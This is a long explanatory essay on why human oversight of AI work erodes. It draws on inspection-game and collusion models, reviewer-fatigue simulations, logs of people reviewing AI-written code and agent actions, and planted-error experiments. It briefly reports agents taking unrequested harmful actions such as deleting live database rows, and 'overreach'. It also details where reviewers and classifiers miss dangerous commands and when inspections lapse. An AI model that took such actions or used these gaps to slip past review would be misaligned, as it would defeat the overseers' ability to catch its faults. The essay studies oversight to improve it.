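| **Manager does not** | Manager 0, reviewer 0 | Manager −10, reviewer +2 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the reviewer always reads, checks waste the manager's money, so the manager stops checking. If the manager never checks, the reviewer stops reading, and then the manager wants to check again. In the only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, both choose at random. Let p be the share of items the manager checks. Skipping earns the reviewer an average of 2(1 − p) − 8p, which is zero when p is 20 percent. Let v be the share of items the reviewer skips. A check averts an average loss of 10v and costs 1, so the manager is indifferent between checking and not checking when v is 10 percent.

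Each side's payoffs determine how the other behaves, so a heavier penalty reduces checking but not violations. If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, the reviewer is indifferent when 2(1 − p) = 18p, so the manager's checking rate, p, falls by half to 10 percent. The manager's costs have not changed, so the reviewer still skips 10 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that solves problems and an AI auditor that decides whether to check the answers. In its general formula, too, the penalty for a wrong answer affects only how often the auditor checks.

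Penalties have no effect on violations only if the inspector gains nothing from them. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the inspecting side keeps the fine. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves both shares. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and checks that cost 0.60 each, inspectors would check 5 percent of passengers, and 1 percent of passengers would dodge the fare.

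Managers do not usually collect fines from reviewers, but a company could reward catches in another way. If each catch earned the manager credit worth another 10, violations would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent.

The theory predicts that, in equilibrium, fines just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checking began.

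So far the game has produced nothing like a truce, because the manager still checks one item in five and the reviewer still takes chances. Real people might not settle at these percentages, either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when both sides adjust gradually, they do not generally converge to the equilibrium. Checking and violations could instead rise and fall in turn, and an observer who arrived at a low point in checking might mistake it for a permanent decline.

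### Inspectors who commit to a rate

The manager can do much better by announcing a rate and keeping to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel, or another device the other side can verify, to decide when to inspect. If the manager commits to checking 20 percent of items, the reviewer gains nothing by skipping. At 21 percent, skipping leaves the reviewer slightly worse off, so the reviewer reads everything. The manager's average loss drops from 1 per item to about 0.2, all of it from the checks themselves, although the manager checks no more than before.

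The commitment to back-check has to be binding, because back-checks soon look wasteful. Once the reviewer reads everything, every result is clean. A manager who learned only from those results, as the lone reviewer does, would stop after 9 of them, or about 45 items at a 20 percent rate. The manager would stop much sooner than the lone reviewer, who stops after 99, because a back-check averts a loss of only 10. Once the back-checks stopped, the violations would begin. Clean results are weak evidence that back-checks are unnecessary, since the back-checks may be the reason the work is clean.

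A fixed budget of inspections causes a related problem if the other side can count them. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. With two periods, one inspection and the reviewer's payoffs from the table, the manager should inspect in the first period with a probability of one in six. If the manager does inspect then, the reviewer can safely skip the reading in the second period and will do so. Even when the inspector commits to a schedule, the other side complies only while inspections remain. A company that promises its reviewers four back-checks a quarter would therefore do better not to tell them when it has done the fourth.

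Random checks may not need to cover every claim. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports a simulation in which an AI trader gave structured reasons for its proposals and an AI risk manager audited 30 percent of them. When the manager verified only a few of the trader's claims in each audit, safety outcomes were comparable to those from full audits. The trader could not tell which claims the manager would check. People might respond differently, particularly if they learned which claims their manager tended to check.

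### How repeated play can produce a truce

In the 1990 exchange, Bianco objected that the game should be repeated, but repetition alone does not create a truce. Von Stengel proves that in his game, which has a fixed number of periods, every equilibrium yields the same payoffs, even if the inspector never learns of the violations he missed. At every stage, each player already gets the least that the other can force on them. Neither can therefore punish a departure from the usual behaviour with anything worse than a return to it, and the players have no future beyond the known last period to protect.

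When the relationship has no fixed end, more outcomes are possible, as they were for battalions that faced each other for months in the trenches. Suppose the reviewer unpredictably skips one item in 20 and the manager never checks. The reviewer then gains 0.1 per item on average and the manager loses 0.5, which is better for both than the ordinary equilibrium, where the reviewer gains nothing and the manager loses 1.

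The arrangement can also be self-enforcing. At this level of skipping, a check costs the manager 1 and averts only 0.5, so the manager has no reason to check. The reviewer would like to skip more, but knows that the manager would respond by checking again. If the reviewer cares enough about future items, this threat prevents further skipping and the manager never has to carry it out. The arrangement therefore has all four marks of a truce: different interests, mutual adjustment, unspoken terms and a penalty for whoever breaks it.

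This works only if the relationship is open-ended and the manager can notice excessive skipping without checking the reviewer's work, for example through customer complaints. If missed faults never surfaced, the manager could not tell whether the reviewer was skipping 5 percent or 50 percent, and the reviewer would have nothing to fear from skipping more.

A truce like this need not be bad for anyone else. In the ordinary equilibrium, the reviewer skips 10 percent of items and the manager catches a fifth of those, so 8 percent go through unread. Under the truce in the example, only 5 percent do. But a truce can be harmful when someone outside the relationship bears the loss. If the manager bears only 2 of the 10 units of loss and a patient or customer bears the rest, checking is not worthwhile for the manager until the reviewer skips half of the items. The manager and reviewer could then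 both accept a large amount of unread work.

### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

Under the truce in the inspection game, the inspector doesn't look, whereas the economist Jean Tirole modelled a supervisor who looks, finds something and keeps quiet about it. His *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a journal article the following year, describes a three-level hierarchy: a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and a worker (the agent) at the bottom. The supervisor has evidence about the worker's effort that the principal lacks, and reports on it.

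In Tirole's main example, a production engineer samples the pieces a worker makes and reports how many are faulty. The firm observes only that goods were delivered. An engineer on a flat wage has no reason to lie, so the firm can learn everything the engineer knows by paying that wage. Tirole then allows the worker and the engineer to exchange favours that the firm cannot see or prove.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the worker loses a bonus of 100 when the engineer reports faults. The worker would then give up to 100 for the engineer's silence. If the firm pays the engineer 60 for reporting faults, the worker can outbid it with a favour worth 70. If the firm pays 120, the worker and engineer together earn 20 more from bad work than from good, which gives the worker a reason to produce bad work. Tirole proves that when the firm observes only delivery, it can't get useful information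 from the engineer however much it pays, and would be better off without the engineer. If the firm has some evidence of its own about quality, the engineer can still be useful.

The favours seldom involve money, because a payment could serve as evidence. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French public enterprises usually sided with their workers and got a calmer workshop in return. Developers on a team can trade similar favours when they review one another's code. One can quickly approve a teammate's pull request in return for a quick approval last week, and nobody could show that either was a favour.

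The parties keep to these exchanges because they deal with each other repeatedly. The worker can also notice disloyalty more easily than the firm can, since the worker knows what the engineer must have seen. Tirole therefore expects organisations to keep such relationships short, for example by moving supervisors between jobs or hiring consultants who will soon leave. He interprets anonymous refereeing of journal articles in the same way, because it turns the dealings between author and referee into a single encounter.

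The model assumes that the supervisor always puts in the same effort, so it explains why faults go unreported but not why anyone would stop looking for them. Tirole suggests one connection between the two at the end of the paper. If the supervisor has to decide how closely to watch before the worker decides how hard to work, reporting the worker's mistake amounts to admitting that the supervision was inadequate. A reviewer who approved an agent's earlier changes with little checking would be in that position if they later found a fault in them.

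Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, go further and let the supervisor stop monitoring in return for a favour. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion under some conditions, including when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. If this holds for AI oversight, tools that make AI output quicker to verify might reduce collusion as well as save time.

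This kind of collusion resembles a truce because it is unspoken and each side can punish the other by withdrawing favours. But the supervisor in Tirole's model cares only about income and has no wish to find faults, so in that respect the model is closer to capture.

### A reviewer who tires

Fatigue can reduce scrutiny even if the reviewer wants to find every fault and nobody would mind them doing so. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a coding agent whose actions first pass through an automatic filter. The filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The share of actions sent to a person is the escalation rate. Nuro's planned filter worked on the same principle.

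Turan describes the reviewer's reliability, r, with the formula

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has checked so far and C is their capacity. Up to C, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 90 percent at the 30th review, 50 percent at the 50th and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

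The simulation uses 125 actions, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test server, and deliberately emphasizes hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and counts the other 83 as dangerous because they should need approval or be blocked. A dangerous action gets through if the filter allows it or the tired reviewer misses it.

The safest policy was to send only some of the actions to the reviewer. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best escalation rate was 64 percent, or 80 of the 125 actions, which let 42 percent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57 percent under full escalation. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72 percent, which let 22 percent through, compared with 39 percent under full escalation.

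Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the result follows directly from it. Fitting the curve to data would require measuring how accuracy declines within a session. The labels are one person's judgement, and three AI reviewers with different instructions agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

But fatigue alone does not produce this result. If the filter chose at random which actions to send on, full escalation would be the best policy however tired the reviewer became, because the reviewer's reliability never falls below 20 percent and an action that skips review is never caught. Sending fewer actions helps only if the filter sorts them better than chance, so that dangerous actions reach the reviewer earlier, with fewer safe ones ahead of them. A company that cut its approval prompts without such a filter would catch fewer dangerous actions.

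The formula also leaves out rest. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who recovered fully overnight could work through the 125 actions in five days and miss none of the dangerous ones. That is too optimistic for real people, but the example shows that the case against reviewing everything depends on how quickly the actions arrive.

### Telling the models apart

The lone learner and the tiring reviewer both check less without any conflict, because neither has anyone to reach a truce with. Only the repeated inspection game produces a truce. The three models should also respond differently when conditions change.

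| Change | Learning only by checking | Truce with a manager | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed fault comes to light | Checking resumes | No change unless faults exceed the tolerated level | No change |
| Half as many items a day | No change | No change | Scrutiny improves |
| A new reviewer takes over | About 99 items of fresh checking | Depends on whether the newcomer accepts the terms | A fresh start, then the same decline |
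| A heavier penalty for unread approvals | More checks before stopping | Little change, because the manager is not looking | No change |

Real teams probably won't fit these predictions neatly. A reviewer might stop reading an agent's work because its record was good, without considering anyone else. The manager, seeing faster approvals, might then set shorter deadlines. If the agent later got worse, going back to careful reading would mean missing those deadlines and admitting that nobody had read the earlier work. A decline in checking that began without conflict would have become a truce, and discovering a fault might no longer be enough to restart the checking.

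## Activity records of people reviewing AI

Code-hosting sites and coding agents record when a change arrived, who reviewed it, what they wrote and whether they approved it. Researchers use these records to find out whether reviewers check less over time, as the models suggest they might. The records cover far more people than a case study could, and they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

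### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub. Over about seven months in 2025, they wrote 11,429 reviews of code from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The researchers sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time and divided them into tenths.

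| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the two ends of each person's record makes the change look as large as possible. Between the earlier and later halves, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. It rose for 52 percent of reviewers, fell for 28 percent and did not change for the rest. The median wait between a pull request opening and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

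The typical AI-written pull request stayed the same size, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in approvals. Reviewers also did not become more lenient with all code. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written code from the same projects, and 728 people had reviewed both kinds. In January 2025, 30.7 percent of reviews of AI-written code were approvals, compared with 37.8 percent for human-written code. By June, the approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for AI-written code, partly because approval of human-written code had fallen.

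Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good and trusted it more. A growing backlog may have made them slower and more inclined to approve. Or they may have inspected less after many good experiences, which the researchers call reflexive habituation. The researchers favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. They argue that a reviewer who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply.

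That argument is weak. The lone learner in the previous section stops checking because a clean record has earned the agent some trust. Comments are also a poor measure of effort, since a careful reviewer has less to write about when the code is cleaner, and an approval needs less explanation than a request for changes. Better code alone would produce most of the pattern in the table.

The comparison with human-written code counts against the backlog explanation, because an overloaded reviewer would probably go easier on all code. It doesn't count against the explanation that the agents improved, which would raise approval for AI-written code alone. Yu and colleagues tested whether approval depended more on a reviewer's experience or on the date, and found that experience mattered and the date hardly did. But experience increases over time, and the median reviewer had written only 17 reviews,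 so the two effects can barely be separated with these data. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, so one agent's improvement is unlikely to explain the result. However, all the main agents received updates that year and could have improved together.

The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it counts reviews, and one pull request can receive several. Approvals make up a third of the reviews if a reviewer comments twice before approving, but half if they comment only once. The share of reviews without a verdict fell by 8.9 points, more than the share requesting changes did, so the approval rate may have risen partly because reviewers went through fewer rounds. They might have been less demanding, or the agents might have fixed problems at the first request.

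Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time. Without one, a log showing fewer rejections could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer is catching a smaller share of the faults. Suppose a reviewer rejects 24 of an agent's first 100 changes and 4 of its latest 100, and that every rejected change is faulty. If 30 of the first 100 were faulty, the reviewer caught 80 percent of them. If the agent has improved and only 5 of the latest 100 are faulty, the reviewer still catches 80 percent and misses one. If 30 are still faulty, the reviewer catches 13 percent and misses 26. Rechecking early and late approvals could show which explanation is right, if the inspector did not know which approvals were early and which were late.

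### Projects that review more of their AI-written code

A later study of GitHub, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written code.

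The habituation finding and the result from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues can both be true, although the latter group sees a conflict. Yu and colleagues studied people who had reviewed the code, so their figures leave out pull requests that nobody reviewed. A project could start reviewing every change while its reviewers put less effort into each one. The study periods also barely overlap, because Yu and colleagues' data end at about the time the share of unreviewed pull requests began to fall.

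The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1 percent of the AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written ones. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work.

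*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites two other findings that show why review counts are hard to interpret. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, which could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing when there is any. The people involved were often steering the agent rather than assessing its code independently, so a busy review thread may contain little human scrutiny.

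### Whether experienced users change their method

People who approve or comment less often may still be overseeing the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes this case for Claude Code. Users can switch on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had reached 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5 percent for new users.

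Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy. It suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and 57 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. But the experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work.

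The published averages don't show whether the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. Suppose that users with auto-approval interrupt in 5 percent of turns, no more than beginners do, and other experienced users interrupt in 12 percent. If the first group accounts for 40 percent of experienced users' turns, the average for experienced users is still about 9 percent. Anthropic could check this by reporting how often people interrupt with auto-approval on.

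Turns may also get longer with experience, which gives people more to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, each instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions and each instruction from an expert about 12. If the turns of new and experienced users had these same lengths, new users would interrupt once every 100 actions and experienced users once every 133. Expertise in that study means knowledge of the task, not familiarity with the tool, so the calculation only illustrates how interruptions can rise per turn while falling per action.

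Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 percent because users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

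In the same survey, developers who gave an agent more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. These are self-reports, but they suggest that some people check less without making up for it in other ways.

Anthropic mentions other possible reasons for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings also steered beginners towards approving each action, so some of the shift could reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. Heavy users may also have worked differently from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

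Watching an agent and interrupting it also protects against only some kinds of harm. A user who sees a bad edit can stop the agent and undo the edit, but interrupting is too late once an email has gone to a customer. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. So stepping in late may be good enough for most work, provided that people still review the rare irreversible actions beforehand.

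Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is the study's best evidence that trust in the tool was justified, because it pairs the drop in intervention with a measure of results. The measure is imperfect, since Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

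### Frequent objections and unnoticed faults

Researchers outside Anthropic have since tested its findings on public data. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in about 46 percent, for example by correcting it or reporting that its code did not work. Both rates stayed roughly level from January to September 2026. Over the same period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the accepted code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent.

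People were therefore still objecting often while handing over more of the work, which is hard to reconcile with a general slide into passive approval. But the number of projects in the data more than tripled between April and September, so objections from newcomers could be masking a decline in objections from longer-standing users. The sample consists of early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the logging tool company's own project. A small language model identified the pushback, and in 79 percent of test cases it agreed with human judges on whether a message counted as pushback.

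Users objected often, but security flaws still got through. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Yet users pushed back about as often in both kinds of session. Anyone who tries a feature will complain if it crashes, but they may not notice a security hole unless they look for one. Frequent pushback is a weak measure of scrutiny because it can come from people who only notice what is visibly broken.

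### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

In Anthropic's production figures from August 2026, people accepted 97 percent of approval prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans. The same people seem to be careless with prompts and careful with plans, though the gap could also arise if they read both equally carefully.

Suppose a user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to any single step, independently of the others, and rejects any plan that contains at least one objectionable step. The user would then reject 39 percent of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) and 26 percent of ten-step plans. Real objections are not independent, and the 16-step result matches Anthropic's figure only because of the length chosen. Still, the example shows that users can reject plans much more often than single steps without any drop in attention.

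People may also have stronger opinions about plans. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Someone who rejects a plan may have spotted an error or may prefer another approach, so the 39 percent does not measure how often people detect faults. In the logs collected by Baumann and colleagues, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1 percent of the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted.

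Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the agent has not yet changed anything and nobody is waiting for the result, while rejecting a command halts work already under way. This difference could matter in a truce, where people avoid objections that cause trouble, but the figures come from individual users and don't show whether a rejection affected anyone else. The figures also combine all users' decisions, and people who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't. The gap suggests that users exercise judgement mainly on plans, but it doesn't show how closely they read commands.

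The share of permission prompts that users reject has fallen to 3 percent, from 7 percent in an earlier Anthropic article. The commands may have become safer as the models improved. But many users had meanwhile stopped the agent from asking about routine commands, which should leave a riskier mix of prompts and push the rejection rate up. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated the two figures in the same way.

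Users suppress prompts with standing rules that allow a type of action in advance. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allowed some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic says that 5 percent allowed any such command and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, such as letting the agent run any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so this rule allows the agent to do almost anything. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

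A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the prompts users still saw. A single click on "don't ask again" can remove hundreds of later decisions from the record, so an organisation that tracks only its approval rate would miss the largest reduction in checking.

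Standing permissions are less tacit than quick approvals because they are recorded in a settings file that anyone with access can read. They would still be consistent with a tacit truce if official policy forbade them and the manager avoided looking at the file.

### When people resist the tool

Some reviewers reject most recommendations instead of drifting towards approval. Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit an offence before trial, and judges were expected to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. If judges had always done so, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. It rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. The median judge overruled the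 recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the reform and found that even the initial changes in how judges set bail eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. Nelson and Winter might have expected the old routine to persist despite the law, but Stevenson's finding does not show that a truce held it in place. Judges can expect blame when someone they release commits a crime, and that might be reason enough to ignore the tool.

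A low approval rate does not prove scrutiny. These judges rejected most of the recommendations, so they would look like strict reviewers in an activity record, but a judge who sets bail out of habit may pay no more attention to the tool than a developer who approves every prompt. Judges also differ widely. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

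Better evidence that people can resist a faulty tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's previous contact with the welfare system. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to be removed from home, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

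A technical fault sometimes made the tool use zeros in place of the real data and display the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that workers could see the correct records and also knew what the caller had told them.

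The county's mistake let researchers tell which recommendations were wrong, which records of AI review usually don't allow. It also bears on the truce explanation, because the workers were willing to object even though having to ask a supervisor is a small penalty for doing so. They may have trusted their own reading of the case without noticing that the score was wrong, but they were not just passing the score along. Because the comparison is between correct and incorrect scores, it does not show whether the same workers would have become less independent after several years with the tool.

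A developer who approves an agent's command usually has little to go on except what the agent displays. But even reviewers with independent information may not scrutinize all errors equally. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers may be better at catching errors that go against their own inclinations.

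### Gaps in the records

Activity records can show that behaviour changed, and sometimes that the same people changed their behaviour. They can't show how carefully someone looked, and even a recording of the reviewer's screen wouldn't settle that. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded ten developers working with a coding agent, cautions that people may read without touching anything or leave a window open while looking elsewhere. The time code spends on screen can therefore overstate or understate how long someone spent reading it.

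A log of decisions also omits faults that nobody noticed, unless someone goes back to look for them. Anthropic did this for sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the damage in each session, and 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample contained only flagged sessions, it can't be used to estimate how often people approve harmful actions in ordinary work. Measuring that requires a test with a known number of faults, such as the one in which Anthropic showed a dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers.

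It is harder to tell why a change occurred, because none of these datasets records what happened to reviewers who objected. A company could learn more by combining its review logs with what it knows about deadlines, staffing and faults, because the models predict different responses to changes in these. Outsiders can't do the same with GitHub's public records, which contain too little about deadlines and managers.

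## Experiments that plant errors for reviewers to catch

A high approval rate can mean good work or lax review, because nobody can count the faults that reviewers missed. An experimenter who plants faults knows how many there are. If the experimenter adds 20 faults to the queue and the reviewer rejects 4 of them, the catch rate is 20 percent, whatever the quality of the rest of the work.

Results from planted errors can also mislead. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so a catch rate means little without knowing how often the same person rejects sound work. Twenty errors are also too few to judge an individual, since someone who catches 4 of 20 could have a long-run rate from about 6 to 44 percent. Reviewers sometimes miss an error because they lack the skill to recognise it, so a test of scrutiny works best with errors that any competent person would spot on reading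 them.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In Anthropic's study of August 2026, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

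Testers caught the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time (143 of 1,053). The automated classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89 percent of the same commands (937 of 1,053). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that testers stopped.

These figures imply that 116 commands got past the classifier and that the testers caught only 5 percent of them. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A reviewer who saw only an occasional doubtful command might read it more carefully than these testers did, so a well-designed second check could do better.

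The catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, and Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command. Some of the decline could therefore reflect differences between the early and late testers.

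Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands during the study. In ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands about that often, a catch rate of 17 percent means some of them were reading the commands, while a rate of 5 percent is hardly better than rejecting commands at random.

The result helps test the fatigue model. Turan's simulated reviewer starts by catching every dangerous action, and its catch rate never falls below 20 percent. Anthropic's testers started at 17 percent and fell to 5 percent. Tiredness might explain the fall, but it can't explain why the rate was so low among people who had seen few prompts.

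The setting might help explain these results. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no data or customers to lose. Approving a destructive command in someone else's test environment is fairly sensible if the aim is to finish the session and get paid. Developers on their own machines might catch more. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual, and Anthropic's testers still missed most of the commands. The low stakes explain the low catch rate better than they explain the decline, because the stakes were the same at the first prompt as at the fiftieth.

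Reviewers were much more vigilant in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed each of an agent's actions stopped about three in five of those that overreached, letting 40.3 percent through. Each person faced seven such actions, compared with one for each of Anthropic's testers, and may have learned to expect more. The actions may also have been easier to recognise. The 13.6 percent result is for one kind of command in one setting and shouldn't be taken as a general rate for human oversight.

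Another group in that experiment wrote permission rules in advance, much like the standing rules many Claude Code users have. Among the first 94 eligible participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked to approve each action. Only 16 of those participants had written rules, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. People with rules also approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. Their rules determined which actions they saw, so this doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

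### Physicians and a failing AI

Approval prompts interrupt other work, so people understandably skim them. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, in which judgement was the main task. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent.

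The AI was always wrong in the final block, so the physicians had to overrule it to answer correctly. They did so more often than not, which is far from blind deference, but they still made many more mistakes than at the start. It is hard to say how many of these mistakes the AI caused, because the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block. Neely does not report how well physicians would have done on the same recordings without the AI.

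Only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5 percent) mentioned unprompted that the system had deteriorated, and 37.5 percent said so when asked directly. A physician can reject one wrong answer after another and blame each on a difficult case. In a hospital, such a physician would protect some of their own patients but would not warn colleagues or ask anyone to switch the system off.

The study also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, in which reviewers form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Committing first is meant to help them notice when the AI disagrees. Cognitive forcing did not improve performance, and in the final block the physicians who committed first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had so few participants that this 13-point difference is only weak evidence that committing first does harm. The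 remedy may have failed because first impressions formed from mismatched cues were often wrong. If so, it may still help where reviewers have good independent information, as the call workers in Allegheny County did.

Neely notes that 38 percent of the participants were still in training and that the failure was far more abrupt than most failures in practice. An abrupt failure should be easier to notice, so it is more worrying that so few participants noticed this one.

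### Steady automation and rare faults

Psychologists were planting faults in automated systems long before there were AI agents to supervise. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed.

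Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The routine caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low, leaving 2 or 7 for the person. After the fourth block, people whose routine alternated between high and low reliability caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate stayed low among people whose routine had constant reliability.

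Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. This doesn't fit well with the model of a reviewer who learns by checking. The low-reliability routine missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, which is plenty of evidence that it needed watching. The researchers' explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device early on and stop revising it if the device always behaves the same way. The subgroups were small, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them.

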